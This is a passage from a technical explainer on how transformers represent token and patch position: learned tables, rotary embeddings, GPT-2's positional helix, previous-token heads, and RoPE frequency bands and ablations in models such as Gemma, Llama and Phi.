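| Sinusoidal | 21.7 | not reported |
| Learned table | 21.4 | 9.7 |
| Learned table with random crops | 23.8 | 16.2 |

Training with crops of the position table raised the score by 6.5 points when the image model could not adapt to the larger size and by 2.4 points when it could. Cropping the model's final features instead gave a score of 20.6, slightly worse than no cropping, so training on regions was not enough by itself to improve the score.

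Some of the gain in detection probably reflects better image features in general rather than less interpolation loss, because cropping the table also helped in a task with no change of resolution. In matching images to captions at 224 pixels, cropping raised the share of images whose top result was correct from 60.3 to 62.2 per cent on one dataset.

Several recent vision models use rotary embeddings, whose angles can be calculated for any grid without interpolation. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025 as the successor to DINOv2, has no position table. In the usual two-dimensional form of RoPE, some frequency pairs rotate by an angle proportional to the patch's row and the others by an angle proportional to its column. If a query and key are identical before rotation and have the same magnitude in every pair, their logit is again a row similarity plus a column similarity, so the cross that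 an ordinary vision transformer has to learn is built into the design.

Computing positions with a formula does not guarantee that a model will handle new image sizes, because a larger grid could produce angles that never occurred in training. DINOv3 scales the coordinates of every image to run from −1 to 1, so a larger grid has smaller steps within the same range. During training it also stretches or shrinks that range at random, by up to a factor of two, to make the model less sensitive to resolution and shape. This resembles Kim and colleagues' random crops. Rotary embeddings may also help because they supply position again in every layer. Yu and colleagues saw a gain from adding a sinusoidal encoding repeatedly, which suggests that this can matter.

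### What the map leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the position vectors. As in GPT-2, this length affects how much position contributes to the sum after layer normalisation. Shrinking every position vector tenfold would reduce that contribution but leave the map unchanged.

Adding the same vector to every position embedding changes the similarity map but not the differences between positions. For example, two position vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to both, raises their cosine to 9/10 but doesn't change the distance between them. If all keys contain this shared vector, it adds the same amount to every logit for a given query, which the softmax cancels.

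The white map in the last layer of DeiT-Ti with LaPE may be misleading, because the separate normalisation adds a learned constant to every position vector. A large constant would make the map white even if a head could still tell the positions apart. Subtracting the average position vector before computing the cosines would show how much structure remains.

Finally, the map does not show whether any head uses the structure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured each head's attention distance, which is the average distance between the query patch and the other patches, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to patches near the query. The distance generally grew with depth. Local heads may be using the position vectors, but neighbouring patches also tend to look alike, so a head that compares only their content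 could be local too.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* (2026) splits each head's combined query and key matrix into *modes*. Each mode pairs one direction in the queries with one direction in the keys, and its strength indicates how much that pairing adds to the logit. The paper then measures how much of each mode's contribution comes from positional mean vectors and how much from content residuals.

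In both models, content-content interactions were the largest, followed by content-position interactions. DINOv2 had more content-position interaction than the supervised model in every layer. But some modes depended almost entirely on position. In DINOv2, these included left-to-right and top-to-bottom gradients and wave-like patterns, so at least some heads respond to the kind of structure visible in similarity maps.

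A large contribution to the logits need not affect the model's answers. To test whether it does, we would have to remove the positional part from particular queries and keys and measure the change in accuracy.

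## Whether the shape of the position curve governs attention

Each attention head has its own learned matrix *M*, so a position curve may strongly affect one head and have no effect on another. Its influence is easiest to trace in models with a position table, such as GPT-2. Other models also carry position in their activations, but researchers have to estimate it by averaging.

### The four parts of an attention logit

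Ignoring layer normalisation, the attention logit in GPT-2's first layer is the product (*e*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) *M* (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ)ᵀ from the first section, where *e* is a token vector and *p* is a position vector. This product expands into four terms, which can have quite different effects.

| Part | Formula | Example of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Content–content | *e*ᵢ*Me*ⱼᵀ | "cat" attends to "dog" wherever it stands |
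| Content–position | *e*ᵢ*Mp*ⱼᵀ | a full stop attends to the first token |
| Position–content | *p*ᵢ*Me*ⱼᵀ | late tokens attend to names |
| Position–position | *p*ᵢ*Mp*ⱼᵀ | every token attends to the one before it |

The softmax exponentiates the sum of the parts, so their effects on the attention weights multiply. If the position–position part is 2 higher for one key than for another, it multiplies the first key's weight relative to the second's by e² ≈ 7.4, whatever the two tokens are.

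The shape of the curve matters most directly in the position–position part, and only if *M* acts on the directions that the curve occupies. In GPT-2's published weights, the first layer's query and key matrices do act strongly on the leading directions of the position table.

Some designs separate the four parts. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), a paper on how transformers handle new combinations of familiar elements, uses attention in which the key's position vector encodes the offset and two learned constants replace the query's position. The position-only part, which the paper calls a "global position bias", then depends only on the offset. In GPT-2, the position-only part has this property only if the model learns it during training.

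The shape of the position curve often governs attention. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a blog post about GPT-2, describes heads whose positional weights fall sharply with distance, fall slowly, or stay flat across the whole text. These patterns are often the same at every query position and depend only weakly on the query token. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, six first-layer heads share an exponential decay over about 50 tokens. This decay needs only a logit that falls linearly with distance. If the weight shrinks by a factor of *e* every 50 tokens, the logit falls by 0.02 per token, which a head could get from almost any gently bending position curve.

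Other heads ignore position. *The self-hating attention head* describes head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (numbering both from 0), which attends to tokens with related meanings and avoids the current token. Its *M* has negative eigenvalues, so multiplying a token vector by itself through *M* gives a negative logit. The shape of the position curve cannot explain this head, but the way it suppresses attention to the current token is useful for heads that do use position.

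### Two ways to find the previous token

One way for a head to attend to the previous token is to rotate the key's position vector forward by one step. This also works for the sinusoidal encoding. On a circle of radius 1, if *M* also multiplies the vector by a strength *s*, the position–position part is *s* cos(ω(*i* − *j* − 1)), which peaks at the previous token. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki describe heads that shift the phases of sinusoid-like components in this general way.

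On a slow circle, however, the peak is blunt. GPT-2's curve seems to make about one turn in 512 positions, or 0.7 degrees per position, and the cosine of 0.7 degrees is 0.99992. For the previous token's logit to exceed those of its neighbours by 1, *s* would have to be about 13,000. On ALBERT's fastest circle, which turns 34 degrees per position, an *s* of about 6 is enough.

A head can use a slow circle far more efficiently by rotating the key's vector a quarter turn. The position–position part becomes *s* sin(ω(*j* − *i*)), which rises steadily as the key moves through the current position. An *s* of only about 80 is now enough for the current token to outscore the previous one by 1. Future tokens would score even higher, but the causal mask blocks them, so the current token has the highest score nearby. The head can make the previous token score highest instead by lowering the current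 token's score through the content–content part, because the current token is certain to match itself.

For example, if the logit falls by 1 with each token going back and self-suppression subtracts 3 from the current token's logit, the previous token gets 58 per cent of the attention, the one before it 21 per cent and the current token 8 per cent.

Yedidia, who had plotted GPT-2's helix, found this second method in the model's early previous-token heads. In head 2 of layer 2, the logits near the diagonal rise towards later tokens, except for a dark line on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. Five other heads in layers 1 to 3 have the same line. In two of the clearest heads, the previous token gets on average about three times as much attention as the token at any other offset, close to the ratio in the example. The method should fail when a word occurs twice in a row, because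 the penalty then falls on the previous token too. Yedidia noticed a later head going wrong at such a repetition.

The argument that attending to earlier positions requires a bent curve holds for the position–position part of the attention score taken alone. With a causal mask and self-suppression, a straight line of positions gives the same steady rise and would also work.

In long texts, a circle alone would give some distant keys high scores. At one turn per 512 positions, the sine becomes positive again for keys more than half a turn back, and with an *s* of 80, a token 384 positions back would score 80 higher than the current one. Something else has to lower the scores of distant keys, perhaps the drift along the helix's axis or another component. For this kind of head, the part of GPT-2's curve that resembles a line may be as useful as the part that resembles a circle.

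### Flattening the steps of the helix

Yedidia also averaged the rows of GPT-2 small's position table in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector and the helix became about a hundred separate points. The model could still repeat two words in the right order, giving the correct word a probability above 99 per cent, and its main previous-token heads produced almost the same attention patterns as before. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100 positions.

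The heads must therefore get the order of close neighbours from somewhere other than the table. Yedidia proposes that early heads spread their attention over all preceding tokens, so their output changes with each additional token and gives later layers a new position signal. To estimate this signal, he fed the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average activation from the activation at each position. By layer 2 the resulting vectors formed another helix, which lay in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the table's helix, within about 10 degrees in every direction, but followed a noticeably different path.

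When he averaged these later vectors in groups of ten just before head 2 of layer 2, the head's attention pattern broke down. This is direct evidence that an attention head depends on a position curve inside the network, but the result could not have been predicted from a plot of the input table.

Head 11 in layer 4 behaves differently. It is the sharpest previous-token head in the model, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as any other offset. Averaging the position vectors just before this head did little damage to its attention pattern, but the pattern changed when Yedidia prevented every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. He concludes that the head collects signals from the earlier, messier previous-token heads. The curve affects the head indirectly, and the position information is no longer mainly in the curve by the time it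 reaches the head.

This head also influences what GPT-2 writes. Yedidia prompted the model to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", redirected the head's attention and doubled the head's output. After "ninja", the most likely word changed from "turtle", at 99 per cent, to "pirate", at 65 per cent. The test is somewhat artificial because the output was doubled, but it connects a positional head to the model's ability to copy text.

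### Positional mean vectors in every layer

Repeating one token is a special input. Song and Zhong instead averaged over ordinary texts. They split the activation at position *t* of text *c* into four parts,

*h*(*c*,*t*) = μ + pos(*t*) + ctx(*c*) + resid(*c*,*t*).

Here μ is the overall average, pos(*t*) is the positional mean vector, ctx(*c*) is the average over one text minus μ, and the residual is what remains. The position and context parts each average to zero, so the split is unique.

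In several language models, the positional mean vectors form a continuous curve, often a spiral, across successive layers. Song and Zhong rescaled each layer's plot because the variance along the principal components grows greatly with depth, so the plots show that the shape persists but do not show how much the vectors grow. Ning and colleagues also found GPT-2's wavy pattern in every layer they plotted.

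The table compares two models on OpenWebText. The rank estimate is roughly the number of directions that stand out from noise, and the relative norm compares the size of the positional part with that of the activations after subtracting μ.

| Model | Position encoding | Rank estimate | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned table | about 11 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | about 9 | 0.14 |

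The two curves occupy a similar number of directions, but position is a far larger part of GPT-2's activations than of Llama 2's. Llama 2 applies rotations inside its attention heads, so its residual stream doesn't have to store as much information about position. A reader who saw only the plots could easily overestimate how much Llama 2's curve matters. GPT-2's 11 directions are consistent with its low stable rank because most of them hold little variance.

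Song and Zhong found that the positional mean vectors are nearly perpendicular to the context vectors. This lets a head treat position and content separately but doesn't guarantee that it will, because keeping the mixed terms of the logit small also requires a suitable *M*. For example, if *p* = (1, 0), *e* = (0, 1) and *M* swaps the two coordinates, then the mixed term *pMe*ᵀ is 1 even though *p* and *e* are perpendicular.

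Many attention heads seem to handle content and position separately. Song and Zhong report that the combined query-key matrix is close to a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank matrix, which acts on only a few directions, and that the positional mean vectors occupy those directions. If the diagonal entries are all similar, the diagonal part compares content with content while the low-rank part handles position, and interactions between content and position nearly vanish. In both vision transformers discussed earlier, however, these interactions were the second-largest kind.

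This is better evidence than the spiral alone because it connects the position directions to the weights that compute attention. But it only describes trained weights, and does not show which features of the curve a head needs.

### Smooth curves and local attention

Song and Zhong found that in over 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the position–position part is highest at the current token for more than 80 per cent of positions. They connect this local attention to the smoothness of the position vectors, the property behind their theorem about slow waves. The blog post *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* also shows that GPT-2's position encoding gives more weight to close tokens than to distant ones.

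The smoothness of the position curve only partly explains where a head attends. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, the logit for any given query changes gradually from one key to the next, but it can peak anywhere. If the position vectors move slowly around a circle and *M* is the identity, the logit is cos(ω(*i* − *j*)), which is highest at the current token. Reversing the sign of *M* leaves the logit curve just as smooth but makes it lowest at the current token, so the head would attend most to keys half a turn away.

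The logit can peak at the current token even when the position curve is not smooth. If the position vectors are random, equal in length and nearly orthogonal, each has its largest inner product with itself. With *M* equal to the identity, the logit therefore peaks at the current token in every row. The constant length of the vectors and a suitable *M* put the peak on the diagonal, while smoothness widens it so that neighbouring tokens also score well.

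GPT-2 has both ingredients, and training presumably shaped them together. But local attention then depends on how each head's matrix aligns with the curve, and a plot of the curve cannot show that alignment. More than half of the heads fail Song and Zhong's test, although every head receives the same smooth position vectors.

### How position appears without an encoding

Any position curve in a model with no position encoding must come from attention. Zuo and colleagues propose that the causal mask can make nearby activations similar, and a simple case shows how. Suppose the tokens' value vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and a first-layer head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. Its output at position *n* is the average of the first *n* value vectors, and the cosine similarity between its outputs at positions *m* and *n*, where *m* < *n*, is √(*m*/*n*).

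The cosine similarity between the outputs at two positions depends on the ratio of the positions. It is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5 and 0.71 for positions 4 and 8, but 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 and 0.71 for positions 100 and 200. The similarity matrix is therefore not translation-invariant, and neighbouring positions late in the text are hard to tell apart. The running total of the values is also a random walk of the kind that PCA turns into waves, so a PCA plot of the outputs for a single text could show smooth arcs even if the model has learned nothing about position.

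Zuo and colleagues tested this on small models with about 10.6 million parameters, trained on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. Their score is the fraction of cases where the closer of two earlier tokens has the more similar activation. A score of about 0.5 is expected by chance.

| Model for the reversal task | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
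| Before training | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| After training | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The pattern is strongest before training, so its presence does not show that the model uses it. Training weakens it in the later layers, perhaps because those layers need the space for other information. Very large random initial weights remove the pattern because they make the attention weights too uneven for the averages to overlap in an orderly way.

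Chi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the length of the activation vectors could also signal position, because averages of more vectors tend to be shorter. In the trained models, length was usually a less orderly guide to position than similarity, and in the last layer for one task the order was partly reversed. Zuo and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to predict a token's position. Probes that used the token's similarity to the last token's activation did best in almost all layers. In untrained models, probes that used the activation itself did worst, which suggests that an untrained model has no fixed vector for each position. None of the signals was fully accurate, although the models could solve tasks that depend on position. No experiment removed the similarity to test whether performance on those tasks fell.

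Fixed position vectors do emerge in larger trained models. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, with different position encodings on texts of 2,048 tokens. They averaged the activations at each position over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages were spread evenly along a curve.

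A small calculation reproduces the first-layer picture. If every text opens with the same marker token and a head attends equally to all tokens so far, the marker contributes 1/*n* of the output at position *n*. Its share is a half at position 2, a quarter at position 4 and one per cent at position 100, so the averages for early positions stand apart and those for later positions bunch together. The same effect could explain the tail of early positions in Ning and colleagues' plot of LLaMA, whose inputs also began with a marker.

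The distinct averages then spread from the early tokens to the later ones. In a version of the model where each token could attend only to the previous 512 tokens, the number of positions with a distinct average grew by about 512 per layer, as expected if attention carries the signal forward one window per layer.

### Removing and stretching the position vectors

Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the activations inside attention and measured the effect on perplexity. The table shows the results for the model with no encoding and the one with rotary embeddings.

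| Part removed | No encoding | Rotary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 6.06 |
| Positional mean vectors, tokens 1–4 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| The same, plus the overall average | over 1,000 | 12.28 |
| Content, tokens 1–4 | 8.20 | 6.63 |
| Positional mean vectors, tokens 4–256 | 10.23 | 6.11 |

The position vectors of the first four tokens are essential to both models, but the content of those tokens hardly matters. Removing these position vectors from the model with no position encoding also made its later tokens lose their usual position vectors, so Dong and colleagues call the early tokens anchors.

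But the first tokens are unusual in ways unrelated to the curve's shape. Many heads give them a large share of attention regardless of their content, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Ning and colleagues also found that the first token's activation vector is far longer than any other token's in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Removing that vector's positional part may mainly disable the sink.

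The rotary results also depend on what remains after the removal. Taking out the overall average as well did far less damage, giving a perplexity of 12.28, close to the 11.98 that Dong and colleagues got by deleting the values of the first four tokens. This may be because a first token left with only the overall average resembles an ordinary token and causes errors in later layers, whereas one without it contributes almost nothing.

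In a second test, Dong and colleagues removed the positional vectors from all queries and keys. In the head they plotted, the attention sink and the usual decline of attention with distance both faded, even in the rotary model. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because with no encoding, the average logit between two positions is the inner product of the average query and the average key, plus the average content–content term. The positional vectors are those average queries and keys, so removing them removes the inner product. The test therefore mainly shows that related content in nearby tokens did not cause the decline.

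Stretching the curve is more informative. In layer 4 of the model with no position encoding, Dong and colleagues replaced all but the first four position vectors with interpolated ones, spaced about half as far apart and 10 per cent longer. On book text of the length used in training, perplexity rose only from 11.92 to 13.54. At twice that length, perplexity was 15.58 with the interpolated vectors and over 1,000 without them. Later layers evidently get position information from these vectors, and can still do so when the spacing changes.

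These interventions provide causal evidence that some heads use position vectors. The evidence that heads need a helix, or circles of any kind, is correlational, because none of the experiments changed the curve's shape while preserving its spacing and smoothness. Changing the shape in a trained model would prove little, since the model's matrices have adapted to the original curve and would probably fail with any other. A fairer test would train several models from scratch, each with a fixed table of a different shape, and compare the heads that form. Vaswani and colleagues came closest when they compared sinusoidal and learned tables, but they reported only translation quality and did not examine the tables' shapes or the heads that used them.

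## Rotary embeddings and how to see which frequencies a model uses

To see which frequencies a rotary model uses, researchers plot how long its queries and keys are in each pair of coordinates. Training determines these lengths, which limit how strongly each rotation speed can affect attention. The model has no position vectors to plot, and a formula fixes its rotation angles before training, so a plot of the angles would show the same circles for every model with the same settings. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of language, vision and 3D models, so the method applies well beyond text.

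### Deriving the rotation

Su and colleagues required the inner product of a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* to depend only on the two tokens and the offset *i* − *j*. They first solved this for queries and keys with two coordinates. The inner product of two such vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them.

1. If *i* = *j*, the offset is zero, so the product of the lengths must be the same at every position. The simplest solution is for position to leave lengths unchanged.
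2. The angle between the query and the key must also be the same whenever *i* = *j*. Position can therefore turn both vectors, provided that it turns them by the same angle φ(*i*).
3. Neighbouring positions always have an offset of 1, so φ(*i* + 1) − φ(*i*) must be the same for every *i*. The angle therefore grows by a fixed amount ω per position. With no rotation at position 0, φ(*i*) = ω*i*.

The solution these steps lead to is not the only one. Su and colleagues chose to keep the lengths of the queries and keys fixed, but multiplying every query by *c*ⁱ and every key by *c*⁻ʲ, for some constant *c*, would also make the product of their lengths depend only on *i* − *j*.

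A longer query or key splits into pairs of coordinates. In a head with *d* coordinates, pair *m* turns by ωₘ = base^(−2*m*/*d*) radians per position, with *m* running from 0 to *d*/2 − 1. The inner product is the sum of the contributions from all the pairs:

Σ ‖*q*ₘ‖ ‖*k*ₘ‖ cos(αₘ + ωₘ(*i* − *j*)).

Here ‖*q*ₘ‖ and ‖*k*ₘ‖ are the lengths, or *norms*, of the query and key in pair *m*, and αₘ is the query's angle minus the key's angle before rotation. The two tokens determine the lengths and αₘ, and their positions affect the inner product only through the offset. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0) in a pair that turns one radian per position. At positions 7 and 5 they become (0.754, 0.657) and (0.284, −0.959), and their inner product is −0.416, which is cos 2. Positions 107 and 105 give the same inner product.

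With a base of 10,000, the rotation speeds follow the same formula as the frequencies of the sinusoidal encoding. If a query and key are identical before rotation and have length 1 in every coordinate pair, their inner product after rotation is the sum of cos(ωₘ(*i* − *j*)) over *m*, which is the (*i*, *j*) entry of the sinusoidal Gram matrix for vectors with *d* coordinates.

Adding position vectors to token vectors gives the attention logit a part that depends on position alone. RoPE instead rotates the queries and keys, so position can only change how well they match. If a query is zero in some pair of dimensions, position has no effect through that pair. For a rotary head to attend by offset regardless of the tokens, its queries and keys need a component that stays roughly the same from token to token.

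### Wavelengths at two bases

Many language models have heads with 128 coordinates, or 64 pairs. Llama 2 uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3 a base of 500,000. The table gives the wavelength, 2π/ωₘ, for five of the 64 pairs.

| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 63 (slowest) | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

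Raising the base leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows every other pair, the slowest ones most. Over 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs do not complete a full turn at base 10,000, compared with 32 at base 500,000. In the slowest pairs, queries and keys hardly rotate within a text of ordinary length.

### The length of a pair as a measure of its use

To see which frequencies a model uses, we usually plot a heat map of the average length of the queries, or of the keys, in each pair. We can measure the lengths before or after the rotation, because rotating a vector does not change its length. The cosine in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so a pair's contribution to the inner product lies between −‖*q*ₘ‖‖*k*ₘ‖ and +‖*q*ₘ‖‖*k*ₘ‖. If both lengths are close to zero, the pair can add or subtract very little.

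Barbero and colleagues made such maps for Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google with 16 heads in each layer and 128 pairs in each head. They averaged the lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slow pairs were by far the longest on average, for both queries and keys. The fast pairs were noticeably long mainly in the first and last layers.

Maps of single heads were more uneven. In the first layer, long queries and keys formed narrow bands at a few pairs, especially slow ones, with little in between. Two of the 16 heads had much longer keys in the fast pairs than the other heads did. Both were positional heads, which would have been hard to spot in an average over the whole layer.

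Ten quotations are a small sample, and the texts were only about 20 tokens long, according to *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026). However, Barbero and colleagues found very similar maps for prompts in Italian, Chinese and Python and for sums of large numbers. Oka and colleagues also found bands over 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi families.

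As a control, Barbero and colleagues mapped Gemma's value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, and found no clear pattern. This suggests that rotation causes the pattern in queries and keys, although values also have a different function. Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, allows a closer comparison because it rotates only half of each head's 64 coordinates. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) shows that the bands of large values in Phi-1's queries and keys lie in the rotated half.

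Barbero and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a base of 500,000, and again found the longest queries and keys in the slow pairs. They report that the bands begin at speeds of about 0.0006 radians per token in Gemma and 0.0001 in Llama. But their expression for Llama, 500,000^(−40/64), is about 0.0003, so the two models are closer than reported. Both seem to make more use of pairs below a certain speed, and the higher base gives Llama more of these pairs.

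A long pair may have little influence on attention, because the softmax cancels anything the pair adds equally to every key's logit. The table compares three hypothetical pairs, using inner products before division by the square root of *d*.

| Pair | Product of lengths | Largest change from moving the key one place | Largest change from replacing the key's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (1 radian per token), same vector for all tokens | 4 | 3.8 | 0 |
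| Slow (0.0002 radians), same vector for all tokens | 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Slow (0.0002 radians), direction varies with the token | 30 | 0.006 | 60 |

The first pair matters far more than the second for telling neighbouring positions apart, although its product of lengths is 25 times smaller. The second pair has almost no effect on which nearby key gets the most attention, even though it would look the most important on a heat map. The third pair matters for comparing tokens by content.

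Long keys can even reduce the attention a token receives, as they do in one head of Gemma 7B. In one slow pair, the head's queries are about (−4.1, 11.3), and its keys are about (11.2, −3.5) for all tokens except the marker that opens the text. These vectors each have a length of about 12, so the pair could contribute anything from −141 to +141. At short range it contributes −85.5. The opening marker's key, at about (−2.5, 1.3), is only a quarter as long, but its contribution is +24.9. The difference of about 110, divided by √256, or 16, multiplies the opening marker's attention weight by about a thousand relative to other tokens. A map of the lengths shows that the pair is active, but not that the shortest key makes the highest contribution.

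### Does attention have to fade with distance?

Su and colleagues argued that RoPE makes the inner product of a query and a key decay as the offset grows, which suits language because distant words are usually less related. Later researchers used the same argument to justify larger bases, since slower rotations would make the decay more gradual.

The original proof concerns an upper bound. Let *h*ₘ be the product of the query and key in pair *m*, written as a complex number, and let *S*ₘ be the sum of the first *m* arrows of length 1 that point at angles ω₀(*i* − *j*), ω₁(*i* − *j*) and so on. Rearranging the sum over pairs gives

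|inner product| ≤ max |*h*ₘ₊₁ − *h*ₘ| × Σ |*S*ₘ|.

At an offset of zero, all the arrows point the same way, so their sums are long. As the offset grows, the arrows spread out and partly cancel. Su and colleagues plotted the average length of these sums for offsets up to about 250, and it fell overall. But the inner product can still rise while its upper bound falls, if it starts far below the bound.

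The decay does occur when the query and key are identical and have the same length in every coordinate pair, since the inner product is then a sum of cosines that all peak at offset zero. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this with vectors of ones. When they instead drew the coordinates of queries and keys independently from a normal distribution, the decay disappeared. Rotating such a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution, so the inner product averages zero at every offset. A single random query and key, repeated along the whole sequence, showed no clear decay either.

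They also proved that a head can have its largest inner product at any chosen offset. We can build a key that does this by rotating a copy of the query forward by *r* steps. Pair *m* then contributes ‖*q*ₘ‖² cos(ωₘ(*i* − *j* − *r*)) to the inner product, and all the cosines reach 1 together only at an offset of *r*. With two pairs of length 1, speeds of 1 and 0.1, and *r* = 3, the inner product is −0.03 at offset 0, 1.54 at offset 2 and 2 at offset 3. It rises again to 1.79 at offset 9, so a head needs more pairs to make the peak clearly higher than the values at other offsets.

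This disproves the general claim that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. It doesn't show that trained heads have no decay, because trained queries and keys are neither identical nor random. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* proposes the narrower claim that a model's ability to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones decays with distance.

To see why this can be true, suppose a similar key is the query plus unrelated noise. The noise contributes nothing on average, so the similar key's expected score is the sum of ‖*q*ₘ‖² cos(ωₘ(*i* − *j*)), while a random key's is zero. The similar key's advantage is the same sum of cosines that Su and colleagues had in mind, and it falls overall as the offset grows. This result assumes that matching queries and keys point the same way before rotation, which may not hold if a head learns different matrices for the two.

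Shen, Yin and colleagues suggest in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* that decay fails beyond the trained length because many query-key pairs form obtuse angles before rotation. Such a pair starts with a negative contribution, which can rise with distance depending on the direction of rotation.

### Rotary offset features and very large values

Some of the longest pairs in trained models have obtuse angles, but these angles don't let the contribution rise above its starting value. Jonasson found these pairs by measuring their contributions instead of their lengths. For each head, he averaged the queries and the keys over all positions, then calculated how much each pair of coordinates in the two average vectors adds to the inner product at every offset. In one head of Phi-1, the sum of these contributions was highest for the three nearest tokens and then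 fell quickly, much like the head's actual attention pattern.

He defines a *rotary offset feature* as a pair whose average contribution stays below its starting value at every later offset within the trained length. Two conditions follow from this definition. Let *L* be the trained length and φ the anticlockwise angle from the average query to the average key, so that the contribution at offset *p* is proportional to cos(φ − ω*p*). (Jonasson prints a plus sign, but his conditions require a minus.)

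- The pair must not complete a turn, or its contribution would return to the starting value. This requires ω < 2π/*L*.
- The starting angle must satisfy φ > π + ω*L*/2. The contribution falls until the query and key point in opposite directions, then rises, and must not get back to its starting value within *L* tokens.

Pair 12 in Phi-1 turns by 0.001 radians per token, and the model's trained length is 2,048. If φ is 240 degrees, its contribution starts at half its most negative value, reaches that value at an offset of 1,047 and returns to half at 2,094, just beyond the trained length. In the head that Jonasson studied, this pair had the longest average vectors. Leaving it out of the sum made little difference at offsets up to about 50, where it contributes nearly the same amount to every key. At longer range, the faster pairs sometimes came back into phase and would have drawn attention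 to distant tokens, but pair 12 lowered those tokens' scores enough to prevent this.

Pair 10 in Phi-1 makes slightly more than one turn in 2,048 tokens, while pair 11 makes a little over half a turn. The largest average lengths increase sharply between the two, as the first condition predicts. To test both conditions more widely, Jonasson counted outliers in three models. The table uses his middle threshold, which counts a pair as an outlier if its average key length is above 9.

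| Model | Pairs that turn less than once | Outliers | Outliers in those pairs | Outliers that also meet the angle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 252 | 99% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 730 | 100% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 464 | 100% | 68% |

If outliers were unrelated to speed, only about 30 per cent would lie in the slow pairs, so the evidence for the first condition is strong. The angle condition fits less well. Relaxing it by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, raises the figure to 94 per cent for both Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so many outliers narrowly miss the definition. The DeepSeek result rests on only 29 distinct outliers. The count of 464 includes each one 16 times because 16 query heads share each rotary key.

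An analysis based only on average vectors can miss exceptional tokens. In the Phi-1 head, only two of more than 800 keys, those of an end-of-text marker and the first line break, made a positive contribution through pair 12. Both received a large share of the attention.

Jonasson writes that Jin, Mei and colleagues independently reported very large values in queries and keys in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules Are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025). They too found these values in models that use RoPE and located them in rotary pairs.

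Implementations pair coordinates differently, so large values are easy to misread in a plot of raw coordinates. Su and colleagues' formula pairs neighbouring coordinates, while common software pairs each coordinate in the first half of the rotated block with one in the second half. A single slowly rotating pair therefore appears as two bands in Jonasson's plot of Phi-1.

### Measuring weights or removing rotations

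The sizes of the query and key weights can be measured without running a model, but they don't reliably show which frequencies it uses, because rescaling can change them without changing the logits. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, use this property to improve how models work after their weights have been rounded to save memory. One version of their method multiplies the query weights for a group of pairs by a factor and divides the matching key weights by the same factor. A factor of 10 would make those query weights look ten times as important, although every inner product would be the same before rounding.

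Query lengths alone have the same problem. Oka and colleagues mainly examined queries, arguing that either queries or keys are enough. But the bound on a pair's contribution is the product of the query and key lengths, so a pair with a long query may still contribute little if its key is short. In Gemma 7B the maps for queries and keys look similar, so this probably did not distort their results much, but the product is a safer measure. Weight sizes also leave out the inputs that the weights act on and, in models such as Phi-1, a learned constant that the model adds to every query and key.

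In an *ablation*, researchers remove part of a model and measure the effect on its performance. Oka and colleagues stopped the slowest pairs from rotating in trained models, without further training, and measured perplexity on texts of 4,096 tokens. To locate each model's band, they found which pair most often had the largest length in each head, then averaged these pair numbers over all heads and layers.

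| Model | Average band position | All pairs rotate | Slowest 10% fixed | Slowest 25% fixed | Slowest 50% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 117 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
| Llama 2 | 54 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Qwen3 | 51 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3 | 43 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Phi-3 | 37 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

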